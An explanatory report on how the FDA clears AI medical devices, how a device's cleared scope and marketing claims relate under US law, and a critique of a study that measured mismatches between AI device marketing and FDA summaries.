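# AI medical devices in the United States: cleared uses, marketing claims and clinical use

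## How does the FDA define what an AI device is for?

An AI medical device is a medical product that uses machine learning or another form of artificial intelligence. Most are software. For example, one program checks head scans for bleeding and moves suspicious ones up the radiologist's worklist, and another uses an ultrasound recording of the heart to estimate how much blood each beat pumps out. A company generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell an AI medical device in the United States. The FDA gives that permission for a stated use after reviewing evidence for that use. A device that works well for one purpose may have no evidence for a closely related purpose.

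### When software is a medical device

Federal law treats a product as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, so two companies could sell nearly identical code and only one of them be selling a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), these include programs for running a health care facility, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain results. Congress also excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians recommendations, on condition that the clinician can independently review the basis for them. Software that analyses medical images cannot use that last exclusion, so a program that reads X-rays is a device even if a doctor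 checks everything it produces.

### Classes and routes to market

The FDA sorts devices by risk into class I (low), class II (moderate) and class III (high). All devices must meet "general controls", which include registering with the FDA and reporting adverse events. Class II devices usually must also meet "special controls", which the FDA writes for each type of device and which may specify how the maker must test it. Makers can sell most class I devices without prior review, but most AI devices are in class II, which usually requires it.

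Makers of class II devices usually submit a premarket notification, called a 510(k) after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. They must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on sale, which the FDA calls the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device. If a device of low or moderate risk has no predicate, its maker can instead request De Novo classification, in which the FDA creates a new device type and writes the controls for it. The new device can then serve as a predicate for others. Class III devices generally need premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route, which requires clinical evidence about the device itself.

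A device is "approved" only if it has gone through premarket approval. Approval requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, while clearance is based on a comparison with another product. FDA rules treat it as misleading for a company to present a clearance as official approval, but people commonly call cleared devices "approved" too. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026), for example, surveys more than 1,600 devices, almost none of which hold an approval.

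Laurent (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, sorted the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices by submission number on 5 September 2026 and counted 1,614 entries. Of these, 1,553 came through the 510(k) route (96.2 percent), 40 through De Novo and 21 through premarket approval. The Congressional Research Service had given a total of about 1,450 on 10 June. Part of the increase is due to timing, because the FDA adds devices in batches. *CDRH New* (2026), the news log of its device centre, lists updates on 16 June and 4 September. Growth has still been steep over the longer term, since the FDA authorised only 33 AI devices between 1995 and 2015, and never more than six in a year.

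Radiology accounts for 76 percent of the entries, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Cardiology and neurology are the other sizeable fields. A study of the list through 2025 found few devices in many of the specialties that do much of the country's clinical work, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

The FDA says that its list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not comprehensive and that it finds devices mainly by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. The list's total also counts authorisations, and one product can receive several as its maker updates it. In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) found 140 clearances but only 104 distinct products in FDA records for software that helps doctors interpret medical images.

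### What substantial equivalence requires

Substantial equivalence is the basis for 96 percent of the list. The FDA's 2014 guidance, *The 510(k) Program*, sets out the test as a series of questions. The FDA first asks whether the predicate, the older device used for comparison, is lawfully on the market. It then asks whether the new device has the same intended use. If it does not, the comparison fails. The next question is whether the two devices have the same technological characteristics. If they differ, the FDA asks whether the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If the differences do not, it asks whether performance data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The same predicate must serve for both intended use and technology. The National Law Review's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on the Evaluation of 510(k) Substantial Equivalence*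 explains that the FDA does not accept "split predicates," in which a company borrows the intended use of one product and the technology of another.

At no point in this chain does the maker have to show that the device improves patients' health, and the predicate doesn't have to contain AI. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023), in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, traced the ancestry of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third originated from devices without AI. In radiology, the task that the AI performed often changed from one device to the next. Each change can be small and defensible, but nobody compares the newest device with the first one in the chain. The researchers also found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI components, which is mildly reassuring, though a recall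 depends on somebody noticing a fault.

There is little evidence on whether AI devices improve patients' health. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device on the market by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had a study of outcomes that patients would care about, such as death or readmission to hospital. The other devices may have been tested in ways the search would miss, since companies commonly submit tests on stored images to the FDA. Even so, clearance is poor evidence that a device benefits patients.

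The review is substantive, however. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that in April 2026 the FDA rejected a petition from the company Harrison.ai to conditionally exempt certain radiology software from 510(k) review. The FDA disclosed that it had put every submission it cleared over several years in one category of image-analysis software on hold during review, in each case partly because of weaknesses in the performance testing or its results. Many of the companies that made these submissions already had a similar product on the market.

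### Intended use and indications for use

The FDA distinguishes a device's intended use from its indications for use. The intended use is the device's general purpose, such as detecting disease on images of the retina. The indications for use specify the disease or condition and the patients the device is cleared for, such as a particular eye disease in adults with diabetes. The maker states the indications on a form, which the FDA reviews and attaches to the clearance letter. They also appear in the 510(k) summary, the public document that describes the device and the evidence submitted.

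A maker can often add an indication with new data and a new 510(k), because the device's general purpose stays the same. If the addition changes the intended use itself, the maker can no longer rely on the old predicate. The FDA has guidance on this problem for products that began with a general indication and whose makers later want a specific one. A more specific claim is more likely to raise questions that the earlier comparison didn't address.

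During a 510(k) review, the FDA judges a device's intended use from the labelling its maker proposes. A company could therefore propose narrow labelling for a product that everyone expects doctors to use more broadly. Congress partly closed this gap. Under the FDA staff procedure for determining intended use, reviewers can require a statement in the labelling about another use if they find that use reasonably likely and see a risk of harm from it. Once the device is on sale, the FDA may also consider advertising and the maker's conduct, under a separate legal test.

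In the clearance letter, the FDA also assigns each device a regulation and a product code, which reveal a lot about its purpose. For example, the FDA (2020) cleared CuraRad-ICH to indicate which scans a doctor should open sooner, and placed it under the regulation for "computer aided triage and notification". The FDA (2022) cleared Caption Health's program to estimate how well the heart pumps, and placed it under the regulation for managing and processing medical images.

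### The dimensions of a cleared scope

A device's cleared scope, meaning everything its clearance covers, has at least six dimensions. The task is what the software does, such as finding a lesion, measuring an organ or ranking cases in a queue. The patients may be limited by age, sex, symptoms or earlier diagnosis. The inputs are the images or signals the software accepts, sometimes only from specific scanner models. The users may be radiologists, nurses or patients, and the setting may be a hospital, a doctor's office or a home. The degree of human review is how much a clinician independently examines the same image before anyone acts on the result.

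A mismatch on one dimension is enough to put a use outside the scope. There is a technical reason to be especially strict about inputs. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by staff of the FDA's device centre, points out that AI methods for improving images assume that new data resemble the training data, and that ordinary image-quality checks may not reveal a failure when they don't.

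Task is the hardest dimension to define, because one model can perform several tasks. In *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, Carey describes Clairity's Allix5, which predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer from a mammogram. Its clearance does not cover detecting cancer on that same mammogram.

### Types of radiology software

Radiology has the most developed vocabulary for these differences. Devices once grouped under the term "CAD", for computer-aided detection, now fall into several types, each with its own regulation.

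| Type | What the clinician receives | When | Regulation (21 CFR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-aided triage (CADt) | A flag on the whole case, with no marks on the image | Before the reading | 892.2080 |
| Computer-aided detection (CADe) | Marks on suspicious regions | During the reading | 892.2070 |
| Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) | A score or category for a finding, without a search for lesions | During the reading | 892.2060 |
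| Detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) | Marks together with a score or category | During the reading | 892.2090 |
| Measurement and image processing | A number, an outline or a processed image | Varies | Often 892.2050 |

McNamara and colleagues found that 59 percent of the 104 products they examined were triage software and 19 percent were detection software. All 14 products for bleeding inside the skull were triage devices. The 14 breast cancer products covered every type except measurement, which the study excluded. Measurement tools are also common. Carey counts 58 of the 211 devices that the FDA added to its list in July 2025 under a single product code for automated image processing, which Caption's heart software also has. In June 2026, an FDA order, *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software*, created a separate class II device type for some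 machine-learning measurement tools.

Suppose a neural network gives each head scan a number between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of bleeding. A triage product moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list if the number exceeds a threshold, and the radiologist sees only a flag. If the company displays the number beside the scan, it is offering diagnostic support. If it draws a box around the suspected blood, it is offering detection. The network's computation may be the same in all three cases, but the FDA asks for different evidence because doctors use the result differently.

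The core evidence for triage software is a test of the algorithm by itself. FindLaw's *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* gives the text of the rule, which also requires makers to report how effective the triage is, for example whether clinicians get to the flagged scans sooner. For diagnostic software, makers test whether doctors read better with the program than without it, usually by recruiting a panel of readers. The rule for diagnostic software, in the eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, leaves the diagnosis to the clinical user. The lighter burden of proof for triage software probably explains some of its popularity with makers.

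The FDA rejected the idea that these types are interchangeable when it refused the Harrison.ai petition. It argued that testing software that searches an image for lesions requires different methods from testing software that scores a lesion the doctor has already picked out. Errors also have different consequences. When triage software misses a bleed, the scan stays in its ordinary place in the queue and a radiologist still reads it, but if a doctor takes the missing flag to mean that the scan is normal, the same error becomes a missed diagnosis. The FDA has written to hospitals about this confusion with stroke software.

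### Reading an indications statement

IDx-DR, which its maker now sells as LumineticsCore, analyses photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The FDA authorised it through its De Novo pathway in April 2018. Its indications statement is only a couple of sentences long, and nearly every phrase limits the device's use.

The statement first identifies the user as a health care provider. This includes a family doctor or nurse with no skill at interpreting retinal images, but excludes a patient testing at home.

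The next part is the task, to "automatically detect". The software returns its result without a physician looking at the photographs first. McNamara and colleagues classified such autonomous systems as a separate type and found only one application for them. The word "detect" also excludes choosing a treatment.

The device is meant to detect only "more than mild diabetic retinopathy". A patient with mild retinopathy, or with glaucoma and no retinopathy, should get a negative result, so a negative result does not mean that the eye is healthy.

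The patients are adults who have been diagnosed with diabetes but not with diabetic retinopathy. The age limit excludes teenagers with type 1 diabetes, although doctors screen them for the same disease. Requiring a diabetes diagnosis rules out screening the general public. The definition also excludes people already diagnosed with retinopathy, so the product is for screening, not for following the disease over time.

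The indications statement ends with the name of a camera, the Topcon NW400. Photographs from any other camera fall outside the indications, even if no human could tell them apart from the NW400's, because the original authorisation was based on images from that model. The statement has no separate phrase about where the device may be used. The main trial took place in primary care offices, but use by a nurse with the right camera at a health fair would seem to fit the wording.

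Many devices have much less precise indications. Delfino and colleagues quote one for magnetic resonance imaging that covers pictures of the "structures and/or functions of the entire body", and the quoted passage names no disease. Makers usually support such general indications with laboratory tests and overall judgements of image quality, and Delfino and colleagues warn users not to assume that anyone has evaluated every possible application.

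With a broad indication, a doctor can stay within the cleared scope and still do something that nobody tested. Looking for liver tumours, for example, is an ordinary use of a general-purpose CT scanner. In one study, three readers looked for cancer that had spread to the liver, using both standard CT images and images taken with less radiation and reconstructed by AI. They rated the AI images slightly higher for quality, 3.6 out of 5 against 3.4, but found 136 of the 161 tumours on them, compared with 159 on the standard images. The study changed the radiation dose and the reconstruction method together, so it cannot show which one caused the readers to miss more tumours.

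### How a device leaves its scope

A device can go beyond its cleared use because of its maker's claims, its users' choices or a change in its software. For example, a brochure from the maker claiming that IDx-DR detects glaucoma would be off-label promotion, which means marketing a device for a use that has not been cleared, and can break the law.

A clinic might instead run the software on a fifteen-year-old, or on photographs from a camera the clinic already owns, perhaps without the maker's knowledge. This off-label use is generally lawful because Congress left the practice of medicine outside the FDA's control of devices.

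A maker might retrain its model to accept images from more cameras. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same afterwards. A significant change normally requires a new submission, unless the FDA agreed to it beforehand in a predetermined change control plan, a list of future modifications authorised with the device. If the maker considers a change minor, it can write a "letter to file", an internal record of its decision that no new 510(k) is necessary, which the FDA does not routinely see. Hospitals could then be using a model that differs from the one the FDA reviewed, with the same indications statement.

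## When does a marketing claim go beyond the clearance?

A marketing claim goes beyond the clearance when it gives the device a purpose that the FDA should have reviewed first. A company can break the law by rewriting a web page, even if the software doesn't change, because the FDA treats advertising as evidence of what a product is for.

### From advertisement to violation

Once a device is on sale, the FDA can look beyond the labelling it reviewed. The federal rule, 21 CFR 801.4 (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021), equates intended use with the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA can infer this intent without proving what anyone privately had in mind. It can use advertisements and spoken or written statements by the company or its representatives, so a website, a conference video and a salesperson's remark to a radiologist all count. It can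 also use the product's design. If a triage program draws a box around a suspected blood clot, that display is evidence of intent, however carefully the company worded its brochure.

The FDA (2018) explains in its guidance *Medical Product Communications That Are Consistent With the FDA-Required Labeling* that it oversees the labelling of all devices but the advertising of only "restricted" ones, a category that leaves out most 510(k) software. So for unrestricted devices, it considers advertisements mainly as evidence of a new intended use.

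Makers often know that customers use their products off-label. A company that processes scans on its own servers could see that a hospital was sending it scans of children when the clearance covers only adults. Under the current rule, which dates from August 2021, the FDA may not find a new intended use "based solely" on that knowledge. The word "solely" matters, since a company that also trained the hospital's staff to interpret the children's scans would have a much weaker defence. *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021), an FDA Law Blog post by lawyers for the industry, says that the FDA's 2017 version of the rule kept and arguably strengthened a provision on makers' knowledge, and that the agency retreated only after an outcry.

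A second rule, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), requires a maker to submit a new 510(k) for a change to the device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, such as a new design, or for a "major change or modification in the intended use of the device". A maker can change the intended use without changing the product. The maker may not sell the device for the new use until the FDA clears it.

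A company that markets a device beyond its clearance is selling a "misbranded" and "adulterated" device. In the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, these terms cover missing paperwork as well as faulty products. Under the U.S. Code's *Misbranded drugs and devices*, a device is misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading, if it lacks adequate directions for its intended uses, or if the maker never sent the FDA a required 510(k). A device is adulterated if, among other things, it belongs to class III and has no premarket approval. A class II program can fall into class III because the law puts a new device there by default, until the FDA finds it substantially equivalent to an older one or classifies it. The FDA has made no such finding for the advertised use, so it treats the device as an unapproved class III product.

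Federal law prohibits shipping misbranded or adulterated devices across state lines, and the government can seize them or ask a court to stop the sales. The FDA usually starts with a warning letter. According to the law firm Covington, the FDA sent one to Exer Labs in 2025 over website claims that an exercise-measuring device used AI to diagnose neurological disorders.

### How big a change is "major"?

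The rule does not define "major" or "significantly". The FDA's guidance on the point is *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change*, issued on 25 October 2017 to replace a 1997 version. It does not bind the FDA or the public. It covers changes to a software product's labelling, while a companion document covers changes to software code.

The maker uses a flowchart to decide whether new wording needs a new 510(k). If the wording alters the indications for use statement, the maker probably needs one to move from prescription to over-the-counter sale or to name a new disease, condition or patient population. Rewording for clarity does not require one. Dropping one of three cleared indications usually doesn't either, because the remaining two are still within what the FDA reviewed. For any other change to the statement, the maker assesses whether it creates a new risk or significantly alters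 an existing one. The FDA notes that a change of user can do this. Moving a device from hospital to home use is more likely to need a new submission than moving it from an operating room to a recovery room, where professionals still supervise.

The same questions apply to wording outside the indications statement if it could affect how people use the device. The FDA's examples include use in a new group of patients and new instructions for interpreting diagnostic data. The agency warns that labelling changes that seem subtle can have a large effect on safe use.

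The maker must also compare the changed device with the most recently cleared version, not with a version made since then. Otherwise, a company could change its claim from "flags suspected clots" to "diagnoses clots" through a series of edits, each too small to report. If the maker decides that it does not need a new 510(k), it records its reasons in a letter to file and continues selling the device.

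The 2018 guidance extends this test from labelling to everything a company communicates. For drugs and for devices with premarket approval, the FDA applies three factors, including whether a claim raises the potential for harm. For 510(k) devices, it considers only whether the claim would trigger a new 510(k). If so, the claim is inconsistent with the labelling, and the FDA can use it as evidence of a new intended use. If not, the FDA does not intend to use it that way.

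A claim can pass this test and still be unlawful because it is false or misleading. The FDA expects sound studies and fair presentation for claims that pass, but not the same evidence it requires for a clearance. A disclaimer does not make up for a study that cannot support the claim.

### Three claims for one device

Suppose the FDA has cleared triage software that analyses adults' chest CT scans for signs of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The software flags suspected cases so that a radiologist opens those scans sooner, but a radiologist still reads every scan in full.

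Suppose also that the program flags 90 percent of scans that contain a clot and leaves 90 percent of the others unflagged. Out of 1,000 scans at a hospital, 150 contain a clot. The program flags 135 of them, along with 85 scans that have no clot. It leaves 780 unflagged, including 15 that contain a clot. The maker then advertises the program in three ways.

The claim "speeds reading" is probably acceptable if it means that radiologists reach flagged scans sooner. That is the cleared purpose, the disease and patients are the same, and the claim creates no obvious new risk. The maker would document its reasoning and keep data on waiting times to support the claim. But a hospital might take "speeds reading" to mean that a radiologist spends less time on each scan. A radiologist could save that time only by trusting the flag and looking less carefully, and the maker has not tested how well doctors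 read when they do that. The claim "flagged scans reach a radiologist sooner" would be much safer.

**"Detects clots"** is a hard claim to judge. The disease and the patients have not changed, so it passes the flowchart's question about new conditions and populations. The maker can also point out that the program has to detect something to flag it. The problem arises in the risk assessment, because a radiologist who believes the software is a detection aid may search less thoroughly when it shows no flag, and may be readier to see a clot in the 85 scans flagged by mistake. The FDA treats triage and detection as different device types and asks for different evidence. Context would also matter, because the agency considers implied claims as well as explicit ones. The phrase is less of a problem in a paragraph about worklists than as a headline over an image with the clot circled. As a headline,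 it would very likely need a new 510(k), supported by a study of how doctors perform with the software.

**"Rules out clots"** clearly goes beyond the clearance because it gives a meaning to the absence of a flag. If doctors treat an unflagged scan as clear, some of the 15 patients whose clots the program missed could go home with an untreated, potentially fatal condition. The claim amounts to a new instruction for interpreting a diagnostic result, which is one of the FDA's own examples, and it adds a serious risk. It may also change the intended use so much that a triage device can no longer serve as the predicate, in which case the maker would need De Novo classification or premarket approval.

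The FDA's 2018 guidance describes a close parallel, a blood test that measures hepatitis B virus in patients already known to be infected, to help manage their treatment. The maker may not promote it for initial diagnosis, even though it detects the same virus in the same kind of sample.

### Sharing research on uncleared uses

Even if the maker of the clot program had a good published study on ruling out clots, it could not claim on its product page that the program rules them out, though the FDA leaves some room for telling doctors about the study.

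The FDA's current guidance on sharing information about unapproved uses is *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025), which finalised a 2023 draft and builds on guidance first issued in 2009. If a company follows it, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication by itself as evidence of a new intended use. The company may send clinicians journal articles, clinical practice guidelines, textbook material and its own presentations of such sources. The studies must be scientifically sound, which for devices can include well-documented case histories and, in some circumstances, laboratory tests. The company should state that the FDA has not approved the use and that the device's safety and effectiveness for that use have not been established. It should also disclose the study's limitations and any sound research that reached a different conclusion.

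The FDA also wants this material kept separate from ordinary promotion. The clot program's maker could email the unabridged article to radiologists, but not in the same message as an advertisement for triage. On the maker's website, the article should have its own page, with no direct link from the promotional page. At a trade fair, the FDA strongly recommends sharing the article in a separate area of the booth. The agency cites research showing that people merge messages they receive together, so a doctor who received both could easily think the FDA had cleared both uses.

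The FDA issued the guidance as final but marked it "not for current implementation" until the White House budget office decides on the disclosures the guidance asks companies to make. It is a good statement of the agency's thinking, but companies cannot treat it as a policy in force until then.

Separate rules govern what companies may tell hospitals that are choosing software. In 2022 Congress passed an amendment that lets companies give truthful information about investigational uses to organisations that select or pay for medical products, subject to conditions. The FDA's revised draft guidance, *Drug and Device Manufacturer Communications With Payors, Formulary Committees, and Similar Entities* (June 2026), includes hospitals and hospital systems among these organisations and would replace a 2018 version. A company may therefore lawfully tell a purchasing committee with expertise in health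 economics about a use that it could not advertise to the radiologists who will operate the program.

### Why clinicians have more freedom than makers

A radiologist who reads the study on ruling out clots may decide to use the program for that purpose. Under 21 U.S.C. 396, reproduced in OpenJurist's *21 USC 396*, the Act does not limit a practitioner's authority to use "any legally marketed device" for any condition within a legitimate relationship with the patient. The same section keeps the existing ban on makers promoting unapproved uses.

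The rules treat doctors and makers differently for practical reasons. The FDA reviews a device for a population, while a doctor treats one person, who may be unlike anyone in the trials or may have run out of proven options. States license doctors and can discipline them, and patients can sue them. The maker doesn't know the patient, profits from each additional use, and is usually best able to pay for a proper study. Barring the maker from advertising an uncleared use until it has done that study gives it a reason to do one.

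This section of the statute fits AI software less neatly than a scalpel. Congress wrote it about a practitioner who prescribes or administers a device to a patient, but a hospital's IT department may switch on a program for every chest CT, including those of patients whose doctors don't know about it. Each radiologist still decides how to use the result, but a hospital-wide setting is harder to describe as one doctor's judgement about one patient.

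### The free speech dispute

Doctors may lawfully use a device off-label, so it is not obvious why its maker should be punished for telling them the truth about that use. Companies have argued that the First Amendment protects such speech and have won important cases.

The best-known case on off-label promotion is United States v. Caronia, decided in 2012 by the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a drug the FDA had approved for symptoms of narcolepsy. A doctor working with the government recorded him promoting it for other conditions, and a jury convicted him of conspiring to introduce a misbranded drug into commerce. The appeals court threw out the conviction by two votes to one. The government said it had used Caronia's words only as evidence of the drug's intended use, but the majority concluded that prosecutors had treated the speech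 itself as the crime. The majority saw little sense in permitting a use while keeping truthful information about it from doctors, and suggested alternatives such as disclaimers or limits on off-label prescribing. The dissenting judge replied that courts routinely use people's words to prove their intent, and warned that the ruling threatened the basis of drug approval.

In Amarin v. FDA (2015), the drug company Amarin sued before the government took any action against it. The FDA had approved its drug Vascepa for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a fat in the blood. Amarin had a trial showing that the drug also lowered triglycerides in people with less extreme levels, but the FDA declined to approve that use because it doubted that the reduction would prevent heart attacks. A federal judge in New York held that the FDA could not bring a misbranding case over truthful and non-misleading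 speech alone. He reviewed Amarin's proposed statements one by one and cautioned that a statement that is fair today can become misleading as the science changes. The parties settled in 2016.

The FDA answers that allowing truthful speech of this kind would undo premarket review. A company could seek clearance for the easiest use, then market the device for the most profitable one, and never run the harder study. In its 2025 guidance, the FDA argues that evidence for one use does not necessarily support another, and that punishing false claims afterwards comes too late for patients already harmed. For diagnostic products, it counts a delayed diagnosis among those harms. The agency also cites reviews finding that studies funded by a product's maker tend to favour the product.

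Doctors once widely believed that suppressing minor irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would help patients survive. When the National Institutes of Health tested this in a controlled trial, the drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but patients who took them died at about two and a half times the rate of those who did not. A salesperson could have truthfully said that the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. For the drug Vascepa, a later trial found fewer heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it, although critics questioned the choice of placebo, and the FDA approved a broader use in 2019. Before the large trials, doctors had the same kind of evidence for Vascepa as for the heartbeat drugs, an improved measurement and a plausible theory about why it should matter.

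Neither court decision involved a device, and a federal judge in another part of the country could disagree with both. The cases also protect only speech that is truthful and not misleading, so a claim that the clot program rules out clots would get no protection without evidence. "Detected 90 percent of clots in testing" would be accurate, and a court that followed Amarin might well protect it. But it could still be misleading, because a radiologist could reasonably take it to mean that the program will help them find clots, and the maker tested only the algorithm.

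## How often does marketing depart from the clearance?

Nobody has measured how often the makers of AI devices advertise uses that the FDA has not cleared. The figure people usually quote, 12.6 percent, comes from a narrower study. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) examined whether companies advertise a device as using AI when the FDA's public documents about that device do not mention AI.

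### Comparing advertising with 510(k) summaries

Clark and colleagues reviewed devices that the FDA cleared between November 2021 and March 2022. They worked by hand because the FDA's website has no keyword search for 510(k) summaries. Of about 3,500 records, they could not retrieve a summary for 2,400 and excluded another 980 because the devices had no significant software. The remaining 119 devices had software that resembled that of products on the FDA's AI list, though the devices did not have to be on the list themselves.

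For each device, the researchers compared the company's public marketing with the 510(k) summary and the FDA list. They called a device "adherent" if the marketing fitted the summary, either because the summary mentioned AI, machine learning or a proprietary diagnostic algorithm at least once, or because neither the summary nor the marketing mentioned anything of the kind. A device was "discrepant" if its web page claimed AI, or used terms such as "machine learning" or "algorithm", although its summary did not mention AI and the FDA did not list it. "Contentious" devices were milder cases, in which the marketing only hinted at AI with words such as "smart".

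Of the 119 devices, 96 were adherent, 8 contentious and 15 discrepant. The table groups them by the FDA's medical specialty panels.

| Panel | Adherent, with AI | Adherent, without AI | Contentious | Discrepant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 38 | 24 | 3 | 10 | 75 |
| Cardiovascular | 3 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 23 |
| All others | 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| Total | 44 | 52 | 8 | 15 | 119 |

In radiology, 13.3 percent of devices were discrepant, compared with 8.7 percent in cardiology, though the cardiology figure represents only two devices.

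MammoScreen, a program that analyses mammograms, is one of the adherent devices. Its 510(k) summary describes deep learning modules trained on images of breast cancer and normal tissue, the FDA lists it as an AI device, and its maker advertises it as one. NightOwl, a wearable sensor for diagnosing sleep apnoea, also counts as adherent, because neither its summary nor its marketing mentions AI.

The researchers' example of a discrepant device is NovaGuide 2, an ultrasound system that measures how fast blood flows in the brain. Its maker, NovaSignal, advertised "cutting-edge AI and advanced robotics". The 510(k) summary mentions an algorithm but does not discuss AI, and the device was not on the FDA's list.

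### What the 12.6 percent does and does not measure

A discrepancy between a device's marketing and its public FDA summary can arise in several ways, with very different consequences. The company may have described its AI to the FDA in full but left it out of the public summary, which the FDA warns omits most of the information that an application may contain. In that case, the agency reviewed the AI, and the mention of it on the company's website is accurate.

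Alternatively, the company may have added the AI after clearance, in which case hospitals may be using software that the FDA has never examined. Or the device may contain no AI, and the company may have used the term for its appeal. The claim would then be false, but doctors might still use the device for exactly the purpose the FDA cleared. Clark and colleagues could not tell these cases apart.

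Checking the FDA's list as well as the summary added little, because the agency compiles the list mainly from the summaries. A device whose summary does not mention AI will usually be missing from the list too.

The adherent category has the opposite problem, because it can include devices that their makers promote off-label. Suppose the maker of the hypothetical clot program mentions deep learning in its 510(k) summary, then claims on its website that its AI "rules out clots". That claim goes well beyond the clearance, but the device would probably have counted as adherent because both the summary and the website mention AI. The definition does require that the marketing "echoed the sentiments" of the summary, but the researchers gave no criteria for judging this, and they had no category for devices that do use AI but whose marketing overstates what it can do.

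NovaGuide 2 has a mismatch of this kind that the study did not score. The FDA cleared it to measure and display blood flow, and to show clots or other particles passing through the vessels, as an adjunct to standard clinical practice. NovaSignal claimed in an advertisement that the device captures data "to identify brain illnesses and diseases that present as changes in cerebral blood flow". Measuring flow and identifying disease are arguably different tasks, and a regulator would probably care more about that difference than about the word "AI". NovaSignal could reply that the same advertisement leaves the diagnosis to the clinical team.

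The proportion of AI devices with off-label claims could therefore be well above or well below 12.6 percent. In an invited commentary, Nigam Shah of Stanford University and colleagues argued that the implications depend on the decisions clinicians make with a device's output, which the study did not examine. Craven (2023) quotes the commentary in a news report for the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society and describes the study's categories accurately.

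Other accounts misreported the study. FDAnews' *Nearly 20% of AI/ML Devices in Study Have Inaccurate Marketing Information* reported discrepancies between the devices' marketing and their "indications for use", which the researchers never compared. It also gave the clearance dates as March to November 2022, which is when the researchers analysed the data. McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication for care homes, reported that companies were marketing AI devices for medical uses without the necessary clearance. In the radiology literature, Shih and Flanders (2024), in *Beyond the AJR*, used "Nearly One-Fifth" in the title of their comment but referred more carefully to "discordant documentation".

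"Nearly 20 percent" comes from adding the 8 contentious devices to the 15 discrepant ones, which gives 23 of 119, or 19.3 percent. This counts a website that calls a device "smart" the same as one that claims AI outright. The journalists were not entirely to blame, because Clark and colleagues wrote in their abstract that discrepancies were present in "one-fifth of devices surveyed" and introduced the subject as a mismatch between marketing and indications for use.

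### How reliable the figures are

If the 119 devices were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the discrepant share would run from about 8 to 20 percent. The choice of denominator has a larger effect. Fifty-two of the devices made no claim to AI in either place, so they could hardly have been discrepant. Of the other 67, whose makers advertised AI or hinted at it, 15 were discrepant, or 22 percent (interval roughly 14 to 34 percent). This figure is more useful to a buyer looking at a product advertised as AI, though it still measures only whether the public documents mention AI.

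The paper also contains some arithmetic mistakes. The abstract says the 96 adherent devices are 84.03 percent of the total, but 96 of 119 is 80.7 percent. The higher figure is an "adjusted" score that counts each contentious device as half a point, so it and the two percentages printed beside it add up to 103. The researchers also put radiology's share of the sample at 82.35 percent, but 75 of 119 is 63 percent. Orenstein repeated both numbers in *Imaging Informatics*, an article for radiologists.

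Clark and colleagues reported that the radiology and cardiovascular devices differed significantly across the three categories (p < 0.001). They used analysis of variance, which compares averages and is unsuitable for counts of devices in categories. A chi-squared test, which is designed for counts, gives a p-value of about 0.6 on the same data, so there is no evidence that the two specialties differ. Their tiny p-value probably reflects only that most devices in both groups were adherent.

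The 2,400 records without summaries are more worrying, since they make up more than two-thirds of the total and their devices may differ from the rest. The starting count of 3,500 records is also puzzling. *Energy-Based Medical Devices in Plastic Surgery* (Gomez, Abdulwadood and colleagues, 2024) puts 510(k) clearances at about 3,000 a year, so five months should have produced far fewer. Clark and colleagues do not explain the difference.

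The researchers were more open about the difficulty of obtaining the marketing. Many company websites required potential buyers to request a demonstration or consultation before seeing more material. A salesperson can say things in a private demonstration that the company would not put on its website, so the study may have missed the boldest claims. The researchers also do not mention a second person checking the classifications, some of which were close calls. For example, the word "algorithm" on a website was enough to make a device discrepant, while "proprietary algorithm" in the summary was enough to make one adherent.

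The sample is almost five years old, and the FDA has since begun encouraging companies to include information in their public summaries that would help it identify AI devices. If companies do so, a repeat of the study would find fewer discrepant devices even if their advertising had not changed.

Clark and colleagues suggested that outdated guidance and the lack of a uniform format for submissions contributed to the mismatches. They wrote that they did not mean to imply that developers were making unsafe or untrustworthy devices. Aphinyanaphongs was blunter in an interview for AuntMinnie's *Marketing, regulatory summaries may differ with AI tech*, saying that some AI companies "exaggerate what is approved". He said that the people who write the marketing may not talk to the people who write the FDA submission, or that a company may be trying to impress investors who won't check the details.

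### Can a buyer tell what the FDA cleared?

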